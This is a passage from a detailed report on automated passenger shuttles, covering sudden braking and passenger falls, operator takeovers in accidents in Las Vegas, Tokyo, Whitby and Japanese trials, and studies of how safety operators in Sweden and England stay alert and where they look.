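Other people can also deliberately make a shuttle brake. Before the Aalborg trial, residents and people who worked in the area expected children to tease the shuttle, and some children did, especially in 2020. They put objects in its way, pressed the outside door button to keep it from leaving, or danced in front of it. An operator said most of them were between 10 and 14, but the logs include cases of children as young as five stepping out to see if the shuttle would stop.

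Some incidents were aimed at the operator. One boy said he repeatedly walked in front of the shuttle to annoy an operator he had fallen out with. Operators described most incidents as good-natured, but a few young people were aggressive or threatening.

Teasing declined in 2021, and people who did not bother to move aside became more noticeable. During one observation, a woman strolled ahead of the shuttle for about 40 metres while it rang its bell. An operator said that people knew the shuttle would stop and saw no need to wait for it. The Norwegian researchers who applied game theory to shuttles had predicted this kind of behaviour. The Aalborg logs contain no count of encounters, so they cannot show how common the behaviour was.

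Hard braking affects passengers in much the same way whether a person or a leaf triggers it. In one entry, a cyclist rode straight in front of the shuttle, which stopped hard about 20 centimetres from him. He smiled, and the operator thought he had done it on purpose. Children told the researchers that stepping in front of the shuttle was not dangerous because it drove so slowly and would stop. They were thinking of their own safety, but a hard stop can throw a passenger to the floor.

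### The fall in Columbus

Lanng and colleagues cite press reports of two falls. In Salt Lake City, an elderly man was seriously injured when a shuttle on a test drive braked so suddenly that he fell out of his seat. The other fall happened in Columbus, where the city's Smart Columbus programme ran two EasyMile shuttles in the Linden neighbourhood under the name Linden LEAP. Automotive Fleet's *NHTSA Suspends Columbus Autonomous Vehicle Pilot* reports that the service had begun only that month, February 2020.

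On 20 February, one of the shuttles braked suddenly after leaving a stop at a recreation centre with two passengers and an operator on board, according to the local broadcaster WOSU. Smart Columbus (2020) gives the speed as 7.1 mph (11.4 km/h) in its statement on the incident. A woman slipped from her seat to the floor. WOSU describes her injuries as minor, and Muir (2020), in *EasyMile suspends tests following passenger injury*, reports that she had to seek medical attention. The braking also threw the operator across the cabin, according to Duncan (2020), in *EasyMile autonomous shuttles barred from carrying passengers*.

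The city took both shuttles out of service. On 25 February, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, suspended passenger service on 16 EasyMile shuttles in ten states. Insurance Journal (2020) reports that the agency wanted to examine the technology and how the shuttles operated. The vehicles could still drive on public roads without passengers.

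WOSU's *Investigation Blames Steering 'Deviation' For Linden LEAP Incident* (2020) quotes the city's report, which attributes the stop to a slight deviation in the steering and compares it to a steering wheel slipping in a car. An internal safety mechanism responded by braking (Smart Cities Dive, 2020). The investigation found no obstacle, so making the shuttle less sensitive to leaves or pedestrians would not have prevented this fall. Smart Columbus adds that small objects, road conditions and the distribution of weight in the vehicle can also cause sudden stops.

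EasyMile called the stop the safest response and said that underground trains and trams sometimes brake more abruptly. That may be true of a single stop, but passengers' risk also depends on how often a vehicle brakes hard, including when it doesn't need to, such as for a bird.

In May 2020, NHTSA set conditions for the shuttles to carry passengers again. EasyMile had to fit seat belts and add signs and audio announcements, according to Inside Unmanned Systems. The city and its partners also worked on adjusting the shuttles, which Smart Columbus expected to reduce sudden stops but not eliminate them. So the federal conditions were mainly meant to make sudden stops less harmful. Seat belts protect seated passengers well but would not have helped the operators in Aalborg, who had to stand.

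### Stopping from 12 km/h

A passenger can fall at 11 km/h because the force on passengers depends on how quickly the shuttle loses speed, and even a slow vehicle can stop very abruptly. For example, a shuttle travelling at 12 km/h (3.33 metres per second) might brake gently, at 1 metre per second squared, or hard, at 3 metres per second squared, which is about the same as in the emergency stops in Merrifield. Stopping time is speed divided by deceleration, and stopping distance is speed squared divided by twice the deceleration.

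| | Gentle stop | Hard stop |
|---|---|---|
| Deceleration | 1 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| Time to stop | 3.3 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| Distance to stop | 5.6 metres | 1.9 metres |

When the shuttle brakes, the floor slows a standing passenger's feet while the upper body keeps moving forwards. A simple model treats the passenger as a rigid body facing forwards, with a centre of mass one metre above the floor and 12 centimetres behind the toes. This body tips over if the deceleration exceeds 12 per cent of the acceleration of gravity, or about 1.2 metres per second squared. The passenger can stand through the gentle stop without holding on, but has to take a step or grip something in the hard stop.

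A 70-kilogram passenger holding a rail at a height of 1.4 metres would need to pull with about 90 newtons to stay upright in the hard stop, roughly the force needed to lift nine kilograms. Most adults can do that if they are ready. But if they take half a second to react, nearly half of the stopping time has passed, and the arm must also catch a body that is already falling. This may be how operators in Aalborg twisted their arms and shoulders while holding handles.

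Sitting down only partly solves the problem. On a smooth seat with a friction coefficient of 0.2, friction can slow a forward-facing passenger at only about 2 metres per second squared, so in the hard stop they would slide about a metre forwards relative to the shuttle, which is more than the depth of a seat. A passenger who braces their feet or wears a belt stays in place, and one who faces backwards is safer because the stop presses them into the backrest.

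### Protection outside, danger inside

The software has to brake before it can be certain what it has detected. Its braking threshold is the amount of evidence it requires before braking. With a lower threshold, the shuttle is more likely to brake for people in its path, which makes them safer, but it also brakes more often for leaves, so passengers endure more hard stops.

A rough calculation shows why a careful designer would accept many false stops. If hitting a person does, on average, 50 times as much harm as a hard stop does to those on board, braking is the better choice whenever the probability that a person is in the way exceeds 1 in 50. Near that threshold, about 49 out of 50 stops would be unnecessary. The ratio of 50 is only an example. It falls when the shuttle carries more people or more of them are standing, so a threshold that suits an empty shuttle may be too low for a full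 one.

People outside the shuttles in Aalborg mostly approved of the braking. Several parents who had worried about the shuttles before they arrived were reassured to see how reliably they stopped. But frequent hard braking can also endanger people outside. Operators reported cyclists riding so close behind that a sudden stop would have caused a collision, and one mother doubted that her children could brake in time. Shuttles in Oslo also sometimes stopped hard for pedestrians who were not in their way.

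Better sensors and software can reduce both unnecessary stops and missed hazards by helping the shuttle distinguish a leaf from a child. Seat belts reduce the harm from each sudden stop, which makes a low braking threshold easier to justify, although they do not change how often the shuttle brakes. An operator can see that a bird is about to fly off but cannot prevent braking that the automation has already begun, so the operators in Aalborg waited at bus stops or took manual control beforehand.

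Driving more slowly also makes hard stops less dangerous, but passengers in Aalborg already complained that the shuttle was too slow. Children found it boring, and many adults said they might as well walk. A full trip took about 13 minutes, compared with 25 minutes on foot at 5 km/h, so walking the full route would have been quicker for anyone who waited more than 12 minutes. Some people reported waits of 15 to 30 minutes.

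Lanng and colleagues nevertheless advise against a higher top speed until the braking improves. The three-metre zone supports their advice. With the gentle deceleration from the table, a shuttle can stop within three metres only from below about 9 km/h. At 18 km/h it would have to brake at more than 4 metres per second squared, even if it reacted instantly. A gentle stop from that speed takes 12.5 metres, and a shuttle that braked for everything within that distance would hardly move on a busy path.

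They suggest making the service faster without raising the top speed, by skipping stops where nobody is waiting or getting off and by building stops on both sides of the path. A northbound trip took three to four minutes longer than a southbound one because the shuttle had to cross the path at every stop. Removing these crossings would cut the round trip from about 26 minutes to 23 and eliminate the turns where cyclists often triggered the brakes.

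## Las Vegas, Tokyo and Whitby: collisions in which the operator's control mattered

The fall in Columbus began with an automatic stop that the operator did not cause. In three other accidents, investigators examined the operator's control of the vehicle, among other things. In Las Vegas in 2017, a truck backed into a shuttle whose attendant was not holding the controller. In Tokyo in August 2021, an operator sent a bus over a pedestrian crossing, where it hit an athlete. Less than four months later, in Whitby, Ontario, an operator was driving a shuttle manually when it left the road and hit a tree.

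### Las Vegas: a controller in a closed compartment

The Las Vegas pilot was the first in the United States to carry the public in an automated shuttle in live traffic. The collision happened on 8 November 2017, the pilot's first day with passengers. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, would normally have ignored such a small collision, but it investigated this one because a highly automated vehicle was involved, as one of its officials explains in Occupational Health & Safety's *NTSB Releases Results of Investigation Into Collision* (2019).

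NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* (2019) reconstructs the events from Navya's incident report, which the investigators checked against video from the shuttle and from a recorder fitted by Keolis, the operating company. Shortly after noon, the shuttle, carrying seven passengers and an attendant, turned into a street where a delivery truck was reversing into an alley.

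- At 45 metres from the truck, the shuttle's sensors detected it and tracked it from then on.
- At 30 metres, the shuttle began to slow down.
- At 3.1 metres, when the shuttle had almost stopped, the attendant pressed an emergency stop button as a precaution.
- For the next 11 seconds, the truck kept coming. The attendant and passengers waved, and he struck the window with his palm to get the driver's attention.
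- The truck's right front tyre then hit the lower left front of the shuttle.

Nobody was hurt, and both vehicles stayed in service. The truck driver told investigators that he had seen the shuttle, knew it was automated and assumed it would stop a reasonable distance away. He then looked left and waited for a pedestrian to leave the alley. When he looked back to the right, he hit the shuttle. Police cited him for backing into a one-way, exit-only alley.

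The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's reversing, together with his expectation that the shuttle would leave him enough room. The one contributing cause it named was that the attendant was not in a position to take manual control in an emergency. The hand-held controller needed for this, which also worked the horn, was in a closed compartment at one end of the cabin.

The attendant said he had thought about switching to manual mode but had very little time, and that manual mode was not meant for emergencies, which was also Keolis's policy at the time. Yet when Keolis applied to import the shuttle, it told the federal regulator that trained drivers would be in a position to take control if needed. The contributing cause therefore has more to do with how the company had organised the job than with how the attendant reacted.

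The NTSB did not calculate whether the attendant could have moved the shuttle away in time. The truck closed a gap of about three metres in 11 seconds, an average of 1 km/h. If the attendant had been holding the controller and had needed four seconds to decide and switch modes, he could have reversed nearly four metres at 2 km/h in the remaining seven seconds. That would probably have been enough if the road behind him was clear. But he had already pressed the emergency stop, which turns off the motor, so he would have had to restart the shuttle first. If he had also had to fetch the controller, he would probably have run out of time.

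Sounding the horn would have been easier, and it is the example the NTSB gives. Waving could not work because the other driver was looking the other way.

After the collision, Keolis told attendants to take the controller out at the start of every trip and keep it available. The automation had worked as programmed and stopped the shuttle short of the truck. Stopping is a safe response to a parked car, but a stopped shuttle can still be hit if the other vehicle keeps moving toward it.

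### Tokyo: a decision to drive on

Toyota ran its e-Palette, an electric bus for up to 14 people including the operator, in the athletes' village of the 2021 Olympic and Paralympic Games. Up to 11 buses ran at once, day and night, at no more than 19 km/h. On 26 August, one hit a visually impaired judo athlete at a junction without traffic lights. His injuries were slight, but he had to withdraw from his event, according to Insurance Journal's *Toyota to Restart Paralympic Village Driverless Vehicles Following Accident* (2021).

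Toyota's early accounts differ from the later findings. BusinessLIVE's *Toyota ends use of self-driving car in Olympic Village* (2021) reports that chief executive Akio Toyoda first said the operator was turning the bus manually with a joystick at 1 or 2 km/h. Four days after the accident, Toyota (2021) said that the sensors had detected the pedestrian and triggered the automatic brakes, and that the operator had also applied the emergency brakes, but that the bus had hit the pedestrian before it could stop.

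The most detailed account is *自動運転車事故調査報告書* (2023), the report of Japan's investigation committee for accidents with automated vehicles (自動運転車事故調査委員会). The committee used the bus's driving data and camera footage. The table counts the seconds from the moment the bus stopped.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 28.1 s before | Sensors detect someone else near the crossing, either a pedestrian or a traffic guard |
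| About 14 s before | The guard holds out an arm with a signal light to keep pedestrians back |
| 9.1 s before | The bus has almost stopped short of the crossing, and the operator presses "GO" |
| About 5 s before | The operator looks towards the athlete |
| About 4 s before | The bus enters the crossing, and the athlete turns towards it without pausing |
| 2.2 s before | The operator presses "SLOW DOWN" |
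| 1.3 s before | Sensors detect the athlete within 50 cm of the side of the bus, and normal braking starts |
| 1.0 s before | Sensors detect him within 30 cm, and emergency braking starts |
| 0 | The bus is at a standstill, after its left side has touched the athlete |
| 0.9 s after | The operator presses the emergency stop |

The bus was in its automated mode throughout. It was moving at about 6 km/h when the operator pressed "SLOW DOWN". He could not steer or accelerate in this mode, only start, slow or stop the bus. The emergency stop that Toyota had described came after the bus was standing still.

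Toyota had programmed the bus to stop before a crossing if it detected anyone on the crossing or on the pavement beside it. When the operator pressed "GO", the bus restarted and kept monitoring the part of the crossing in its own lane, but ignored the pavement. Otherwise, a guard standing on the pavement all day would have kept the bus from moving. The software could not predict who was about to step into the road, so the operator had to make that judgement.

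Pressing "GO" gave the bus clearance to proceed, but it also switched off the protection that Toyota had designed for someone about to walk onto a crossing. The bus still monitored a narrow zone along its path and sides, but Toyota had designed that zone to detect objects the bus passes, not a person who walks into its side. In the 0.3 seconds between the last two sensor readings, the gap to the athlete shrank by about 20 cm. At that rate, he reached the bus about half a second before it stopped.

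The committee concluded that the operator had judged the situation too late. About four seconds before the bus came to a standstill, he could have seen that the athlete was going to cross, but he pressed "SLOW DOWN" only 2.2 seconds before the standstill. Allowing for a normal reaction time, the committee put the delay at 0.8 to 1.2 seconds. He might also have avoided the accident if, at the earlier decision, he had let the bus stop completely and watched for about five seconds.

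The operator had some reason to expect the athlete to wait. The guard's arm was out, and guards holding pedestrians back had repeatedly asked operators to clear the junction quickly. But the athlete could not see the arm, and the guard did not call out to him, although the security company had told its guards to do so. The company had trained them to give buses priority, following the organisers' manual, while Toyota and the organisers themselves understood that pedestrians had priority.

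The committee also blamed the planning. Toyota had asked for traffic lights at all crossings, but the organisers refused because of cost and a lack of power supply. Toyota thought the junction needed six guards, but only two were there. In 2019, Toyota had also presented the vehicle as equivalent to Level 4, although the buses ran at Level 2. The committee thought this might have misled the people involved.

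It is still unclear whether the emergency stop would have prevented the collision if the operator had pressed it at 2.2 seconds. The committee tried to simulate this but did not get the braking data it needed from Toyota. Pressing the button also disrupted the service, because every other bus had to halt at its next stop and specialists had to recover the one that had stopped. This may have made "SLOW DOWN" more attractive, but operators were willing to use the emergency stop and had pressed it 42 times during the Olympics. The committee could not interview the operator, so his reasons are unknown.

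The emergency stop also cut all power before the bus had saved its detailed sensor data, so the committee had to work without that data. As late as December 2022, a list of Japanese accidents in Iwata's presentation *近年の自動運転車（LV2）の公道実証実験における事故事例について* (2022) still said that the operator braked in an emergency before the impact. Iwata headed the automated driving group at the institute that carried out the investigation.

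The police took a narrower view than the committee later did. Jiji Press' *選手村事故、書類送検 自動運転バス操作のトヨタ社員* (2022) reports that officers referred the operator, a Toyota employee, to prosecutors in January 2022 on suspicion of negligent driving that caused an injury. According to people close to the investigation, he admitted the allegation, and the police found nothing wrong with how the bus was built or functioned. Their finding is compatible with the committee's account, since the bus worked as designed. The design left the prediction to the operator, which the committee thought was reasonable given the technology available.

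The service resumed on 31 August under new rules. Toyota gave operators manual control of acceleration, braking and stopping, made the warning sound louder and put more crew on board. The number of guides at junctions rose from 6 to more than 20, with separate groups for vehicles and pedestrians. Toyota gave operators more control even though a person had misjudged the situation in the accident. This makes sense if part of the problem was that the operator had only a few buttons to control the speed, which the committee considered possible but could not confirm.

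### Whitby: a crash in manual mode

The Whitby shuttle was an Olli, made by the American company Local Motors. Road testing began on 24 August 2021, according to Ontario Tech University (2021), and the shuttle later carried passengers on a six-kilometre loop from the railway station. insauga's *Whitby autonomous bus was in manual mode at the time of crash* (2022) gives its maximum speed as 20 km/h.

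At about 3.50 p.m. on 16 December, the shuttle was heading south on Watson Street West when it went out of control, crossed the opposite lane, left the road and hit a tree, according to the police statement in *Durham Police* (Today's Northumberland, 2022). The 23-year-old attendant, who was alone on board, suffered life-threatening injuries. The town suspended the service, and the police investigated with Ontario's labour ministry (CTV News, *1 person taken to hospital after collision in Whitby*).

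In January 2022, the police announced that the shuttle had been in manual mode before and during the crash. Global News quotes their conclusion that the hazard mitigation systems designed for autonomous mode "were disabled". In February, Durham Region Transit (2022), the public transport authority, confirmed both points, though it wrote that these systems "were not engaged". The police presented the disabling as a consequence of manual mode, so the systems most likely worked only while the automation was driving, although "disabled" could suggest that someone had switched them off separately.

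The authority also said that the shuttle was not in service and that the attendant had been driving it. It expected the attendant to recover fully. Local Motors was closing down at the time, which the authority said was unrelated to the crash.

These findings establish which mode the shuttle was in, but not why it left the road. A mistake at the controls, a mechanical fault or a sudden illness would all fit them. They also do not specify what the inactive systems did. If these included automatic braking for obstacles, they might have slowed the shuttle before it reached the tree had they been active, depending on how sharply it swerved and whether its brakes worked.

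A crash like this can cause serious injuries even at a low top speed. If the limit of 20 km/h also applied in manual mode, the impact could have been about as hard as a fall from 1.6 metres. A standing operator can be thrown head first against the interior. A driver with a seat belt and an airbag would be much better protected.

### When taking over makes things worse

The remedy in Las Vegas was to give the operator better access to the controller. That would not have helped in Tokyo, where the operator had the buttons in front of him but wrongly judged the crossing safe, or in Whitby, where the attendant was already in control. Pilot projects nevertheless assume that a person who takes over makes the vehicle safer. The Whitby collision alone can't establish whether this is true, because nobody has published what the automation would have done on that stretch of road.

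An accident in Tokyo's Marunouchi district in March 2020 comes closer to a test of whether the operator's control mattered. The Japanese transport ministry (MLIT) describes it in *自動運転実証実験中に発生した交通事故の概要*. During preparations for a trial, a Navya Arma was pulling in towards a stop with a parked car partly in its way. The shuttle detected the car and slowed down, then briefly lost track of it and accelerated. The operator applied the weaker of two manual brakes.

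Immediately afterwards, the sensors detected the car again and the automation commanded hard braking, but the manual intervention cancelled the command. About half a second later the operator switched to the stronger manual brake, but the shuttle was still braking when it scraped the car. A shuttle travelling at 10 km/h covers 1.4 metres in half a second, so even a short period of weak braking can result in a collision.

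Navya analysed the logs, ran simulations and repeated the situation with a real vehicle. It concluded that the shuttle would have stopped in time if the operator had done nothing, or if he had pressed the emergency stop straight away. Navya had an interest in this result, since it put the blame on the operator. But the company running the trial, now called BOLDLY, investigated further and also found that the intervention was the direct cause, and that the unstable sensor reading had prompted it. The operator's decision was understandable, because he saw the shuttle accelerate towards a parked car and could not know that the automation was about to brake harder than he was.

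Taking over only part of the driving has caused other accidents. MLIT's *地域コミッティ向け事故事例紹介* (2025) presents simplified versions of real cases from Japanese trials of automated vehicles. In one, a driver on a hill steered round a stopped vehicle by hand but left the accelerator to the automation. Once the road ahead was clear, the system accelerated sharply and a passenger fell. In another, the driver controlled the speed while the system steered. When part of the software failed, the partial manual control prevented the vehicle from bringing itself safely to a stop as it should have, and it hit a structure beside the road.

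Drivers can also be mistaken about which mode the vehicle is in. In one of the ministry's cases, a driver accidentally switched to manual mode and did not notice, so nobody was steering when the vehicle drifted left. In another, the driver had steered manually past a parked car and tried to switch back to automated mode, but the conditions for it were not met. He stopped controlling the vehicle, and it hit a roadside structure. Shuttle operators make the same switch every time they manually pass a van. A clear signal of the current mode and an alarm when a switch fails would help.

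Manual mode can also remove protection that the operator believes is still there. In August 2020, a converted Isuzu bus touched a fence post while making a tight U-turn in the city of Otsu. Iwata reports that the driver had taken over the steering and brakes about eight seconds earlier. He was driving very slowly and checking his mirrors, but he misjudged the bus's width because a lidar sensor stuck out from the body. The bus did not detect obstacles or brake for them during manual intervention, but that did not cause the accident, because the system could not recognise fence posts in automated mode either.

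An override can come too late to prevent a collision. In August 2025, an automated bus in Hachioji, in western Tokyo, suddenly turned left at about 20 km/h and hit a roadside tree. According to the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *八王子市（高尾地区）における自動運転バスの衝突事故* (2025), the bus was running at Level 2 with a driver on board, and three of the 15 people in it suffered slight injuries. The software had used an outdated target position and tried to steer back to it, and the collision avoidance did not respond. This flaw had existed since the system was developed.

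At 20 km/h, a bus travels 5.6 metres in one second, which can be further than the distance to the kerb. A driver who needs a second to react to a sudden swerve may have no chance to correct it. In Hitachi in 2020, another bus swerved at 30 km/h and hit a guardrail even though its driver steered and braked. In an update on the Hachioji accident in December 2025, the Tokyo Metropolitan Government planned limits on sudden steering, an independent collision avoidance system and advance training for drivers. The technical changes are likely to help more than the training, which can shorten a driver's reaction only a little.

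An override is therefore most likely to improve safety when the operator notices the problem early and takes over completely without losing a stronger protection. Braking hard usually meets these conditions better than steering, although a hard stop also puts passengers at risk. Even an emergency stop may not prevent a collision if the danger comes from another vehicle, as in Las Vegas.

### Rare accidents among many interventions

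One can object that these accidents are very rare compared with the number of times operators step in without trouble. In Merrifield, operators stopped the shuttle or drove it round an obstacle 638 times without a crash. The Las Vegas shuttle, which the NTSB investigated after a collision scraped a panel on the first day, ran for 1,515 hours and carried 32,827 people during its year of operation.

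A handful of accidents cannot show that overrides are dangerous in general, since these cases came to attention because something went wrong. When an operator brakes in time for a cyclist, there is usually no investigation and often no record, so the benefits of taking over are much harder to count than the failures.

However, the uneventful interventions are only limited evidence of safety. If no crash follows 638 operator actions, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 210, at the usual 95 per cent limit and assuming independent actions. At the 30 interventions an hour observed in Bergedorf, that would mean a crash about every seven hours. The real rate is surely much lower, but demonstrating this would take many thousands of interventions. Most interventions also happen when there is no immediate danger, so they reveal little about how well operators perform when there is.

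The single accident in Whitby is not enough to calculate an accident rate for manual driving. Durham Region Transit gives a total of 2,390 kilometres for the pilot, with manual and automated driving combined. One crash in that distance is compatible with a long-term average of anywhere from one every 430 kilometres to one every 94,000 kilometres.

Japan's national figures do not separate manual driving errors from other incidents unrelated to the automation. For 2024, MLIT knew of five incidents in Japanese trials that were related to the automated driving functions and ten that were not, excluding vehicle faults. In one of the ten, a driver took over to pass a stopped vehicle, continued by hand and failed to stop before a level crossing, where the barrier came down onto the automated vehicle. In another, a bus ran into the back of an automated vehicle.

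A fair comparison of manual and automated driving would need the distance driven in each mode and a measure of how difficult the driving was. Operators take over at blocked lanes and confusing junctions, and they drive by hand in depots and on the way to the route. Manual driving could therefore have more accidents per kilometre even if the operators were better drivers than the automation. Sometimes it is also unclear at first which mode was in use. After a shuttle in Tokyo touched a kerb in February 2026, Tokyo Metropolitan Government stated in *シャトルバス（自動運転機能レベル２搭載）の接触事故の発生について* (2026) that it was still investigating whether the automation or the driver had been in control.

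Pilot projects can reduce the risks of manual mode without knowing how often it leads to accidents. The Navya shuttle in Marunouchi had a function called Assisted Manual Driving, which brakes for detected obstacles while a person is driving. The company had agreed with Navya to leave it off. After the accident, the company decided to use the function and to check that it was working before each service. It also told operators to switch to manual mode well before they reached a parked vehicle, and to keep a hand ready at the emergency button wherever a collision was possible. Operators on public roads now needed an additional company qualification, renewed every six months.

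Operators usually take over to pass something that is too close for the automation. If automatic braking stays on in manual mode with the same safety zone, they won't be able to pass it either. The zone would have to be smaller in manual mode, just large enough to prevent contact at low speed. This would give operators room to manoeuvre but leave less time to brake if they misjudged the gap.

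## Operators in Sweden and England: supervising a shuttle as a job

In the Tokyo collision, the operator reacted about a second too late, and the investigators never learned why. *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles* is a study of all eight people who operated the shuttles in Linköping, Sweden. It examines their alertness and where they look on an ordinary working day.

Linköping had three shuttles, from EasyMile and Navya, which drove at about 13 km/h on a 3.7-kilometre route through a university campus and a nearby suburb. The operators were bus drivers who had taken a four-day course designed by the manufacturers. They spent 60 per cent of their working days on the shuttles and drove city buses or trams on the rest. On the shuttles, unlike on the buses, they could take a short break whenever they needed one.

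### Short nights but little sleepiness

Study B, the longer of the two studies, followed the operators for 62 days between August and October 2023. The operators wore wristbands that recorded their sleep. Before and after each shift, they rated their sleepiness on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep), and their stress on a similar scale.

Operators had slept less than six hours before 27 per cent of the shifts (the published percentages are consistent with 42 short nights out of 153). They rated their sleepiness at 7 or higher, which the researchers counted as sleepy, only about 1 per cent of the time. Their average rating was 3.1 before a shift and 3.2 after it. Nobody reported being stressed, and an operator rated their fitness to drive below 50 per cent only once.

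The researchers think the mismatch between short sleep and low sleepiness needs further study. The timing of the operators' ratings could explain part of it. In Study A, in May 2021, operators rated their sleepiness every five minutes during the first and last hours of one afternoon shift. Sleepiness rose by about one point over 50 minutes of driving without a break. Blinks also became longer and heart rates fell, both signs of fatigue. But ratings in the last hour were not significantly higher than in the first, so the increase probably wore off during breaks. Ratings taken only before and after a shift would miss a temporary peak in the middle.

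The researchers estimated peak sleepiness with a mathematical model based on recent sleep, time of day and time spent on the task. The predicted peak was above 7 in about 4 per cent of shifts, which is still low.

These results are reassuring about Linköping but may not apply elsewhere. The employer had picked the operators for their good health and dedication and scheduled enough rest between shifts, so the researchers call their findings a best-case scenario. Even in this group, two of the eight said that at least once a month they got so sleepy that driving was difficult or they had to stop. The question covered all their professional driving, including buses and trams.

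### Where the operators looked

In Study A, the operators also wore glasses that recorded where they were looking. The researchers chose six places on the route, such as bus stops, crossings and junctions, and decided in advance which directions an operator had to check at each. They then used the videos to note which checks the operators missed.

| Direction | Share of all glances | Required checks missed |
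|---|---|---|
| Forward | 39% | 0 to 21%, depending on the place and the hour |
| Left | 19% | 21% |
| Right | 18% | 38% |
| Rear | 9% | 58% |

One of the places was a right turn where the shuttle had to give way. An EasyMile shuttle waited there for the operator's clearance. Operators failed to look left in 22 per cent of cases in the first hour and 38 per cent in the last. They failed to look right in 43 per cent of cases in the first hour and 25 per cent in the last. They spent about a tenth of the time looking at the shuttle's screen, probably because they gave the clearance on it. The Tokyo collision showed that giving clearance is unsafe if the operator hasn't checked properly first.

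The glasses recorded only where operators looked, so some who did not glance toward a cyclist may still have noticed movement at the edge of their vision. Bus drivers may also skip some of these checks, and the study did not film the same people driving an ordinary bus, so it cannot show how much of the missed checking was due to the automation.

The researchers suggest that the operators relied on the shuttle, could not stay attentive for so long, or both. The service had been running for over a year by then, and the operators knew where the shuttle tended to make mistakes. Tiredness is not a convincing explanation, because the operators divided their glances in almost the same way in both hours.

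Operators' phone use fits this explanation. They looked at a phone 3 per cent of the time overall, but about 10 per cent of the time at one bus stop. Some of the phone use was for work, and they seem to have chosen a moment when they thought little could happen. But as the shuttle pulled in at that stop, they missed more than 80 per cent of the required checks to the rear.

Operators also looked away from the road to watch the shuttle's display. It showed what the sensors had detected, so an operator could slow the shuttle gently before it braked hard. But an operator watching the display is less likely to spot a hazard that the sensors have missed.

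Nothing went wrong during the recorded drives. At other times, shuttles in Linköping ran red lights and hit obstacles hard enough to knock sensors out of place, and each time the operator on board did not prevent the mistake. The researchers know of these events only from anecdotes, so they cannot say how often these mistakes happened.

### Bus drivers who became supervisors

In *Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project*, Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst (2024) describe a trial in Oxfordshire, England, of an electric minibus fitted with an automated driving system from Fusion Processing. Operators sat in the driver's seat and could take over with the steering wheel, accelerator or brake.

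The first service ran for five weeks in February and March 2023 on a 12-minute loop through a business park with a 20 mph limit. The second ran for seven weeks in June and July and connected the business park with Didcot Parkway railway station. The 10-kilometre round trip took about 40 minutes, and the bus could reach 40 mph (65 km/h), far faster than most shuttles.

First Bus, the operating company, advertised the job on a noticeboard at a depot west of London. It chose six drivers based on their experience, their collisions in the previous five years, public complaints about them and their attitude to the trial. The six had driven buses for 4 to 16 years.

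The operators' training took less than two days. It began with two or three hours on a disused runway, followed by a morning in a classroom and four hours on the route. All six shared the route session, so each had about 40 minutes at the wheel if they divided it equally. Everyone had to complete at least two laps in the driver's seat, but there was no formal test. The trainer put the runway before the classroom because he thought the explanations would mean more to people who had already felt how the bus behaved, and the operators agreed.

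Conductors in Michigan and operators in Bavaria trained for much longer. One reason may be that they had to learn to steer a shuttle with a hand-held controller, while the drivers in Oxfordshire already knew how to use a steering wheel and pedals. Flower and colleagues warn that people without this experience might need stricter selection and more training. The six drivers also learned much outside their official training hours, since Fusion's engineers rode with them on most days at first and explained what the bus could and could not do.

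Even experienced drivers were nervous at first. One was scared when the bus accelerated quickly to 20 mph, and took over at every T-junction and roundabout. Several worried about how close the bus came to the kerb. The vehicle's position in the lane was one of the operators' main worries, so Flower and colleagues recommend that future training cover it.

### How they decided to take over

The trainer told operators to take control whenever they were in doubt. In the first weeks they often took over for this reason, because they did not yet know what the bus would do. Three operators said they took over two to four times per lap, not counting places where manual driving was always necessary. That is 10 to 20 times an hour, which is within the range observers counted in the Hamburg pilots.

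By the summer, the operators trusted the bus more, and it had also improved. One said that it met a situation it could not handle only once or twice per trip. Most of the other takeovers were for comfort or to avoid delays. Near an old power station, for example, the bus tended to brake harshly, so one operator often took over before he got there. Operators also drove manually in heavy traffic to avoid holding up the vehicles behind. When the bus was empty and the road was quiet, they let it drive almost the whole route.

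The number of takeovers therefore depended partly on who was on board. An operator could take over on a stretch of road at eight in the morning but not at noon, even if the automation drove it the same way both times.

Greater trust also made operators slower to step in. One said that when the bus drifted, he now waited until it started to cross the white line. Another did not take over at once when the bus went up on the kerb at a roundabout, because it usually corrected itself. Neither service had an accident or a near miss, but an operator who waits has less time to act when the bus does not correct itself. Flower and colleagues mention that trust could become excessive, though they did not measure whether it did.

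### Two jobs in one seat

The operators kept the normal duties of a bus driver and also had to supervise the automation. They charged the bus, cleaned its sensors and cameras, and used icons on a tablet to confirm how it should proceed at crossings and junctions. One operator noticed that pressing the icons in the wrong order could make the bus brake harshly. He reported the problem and Fusion corrected it. This kind of feedback was missing in Merrifield.

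The operators disagreed about who was responsible while the bus drove itself. The trainer said the operator was legally responsible. One operator said the machine had no responsibility, while another thought it had some because it was in control. A third put his own part in the driving at two out of ten and the system's at eight, based on how long each was driving. Flower and colleagues recommend that training make responsibility clearer. Unclear responsibility could affect safety as well as liability, because an operator who thinks the system shares it may wait longer before stepping in.

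All six enjoyed the work. They said they were never bored, had no trouble concentrating and felt less tired than after a normal shift. Their reasons included not having to steer, but also some unrelated to the automation, such as having fewer passengers and no cash to handle.

The conditions were also unusually good. The operators mostly worked in pairs, swapped seats every hour or two and spent only about two days a week on the bus. They found the trial new and exciting and wanted to stay in it, which may have made their answers more positive. Most would have accepted longer stints at the wheel because they were used to driving ordinary buses for four hours at a time. Flower and colleagues think longer shifts may be possible on similarly busy routes. The interviews are weak support for this because the evaluation did not measure reaction times or gaze, and the Linköping operators also felt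 alert but still missed many of the required checks.

### Why it is hard to watch a system that mostly works

A supervisor has to notice the rare moment when something goes wrong. People get worse at this the longer they watch, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Flower and colleagues cite research by Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews in which attention dropped after about fifteen minutes. Trying harder only partly helps, because sustained watching is tiring.

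Supervisors can also lose track of what is happening around the vehicle. A driver has to keep checking the position and speed of other road users to choose the next movement, but a supervisor can stop checking without any immediate consequence and must then reassess the traffic before taking over. If that takes two seconds, a shuttle at 13 km/h travels about 7 metres, while the Oxfordshire bus at 65 km/h travelled about 36, which left much less room for a lapse in attention.

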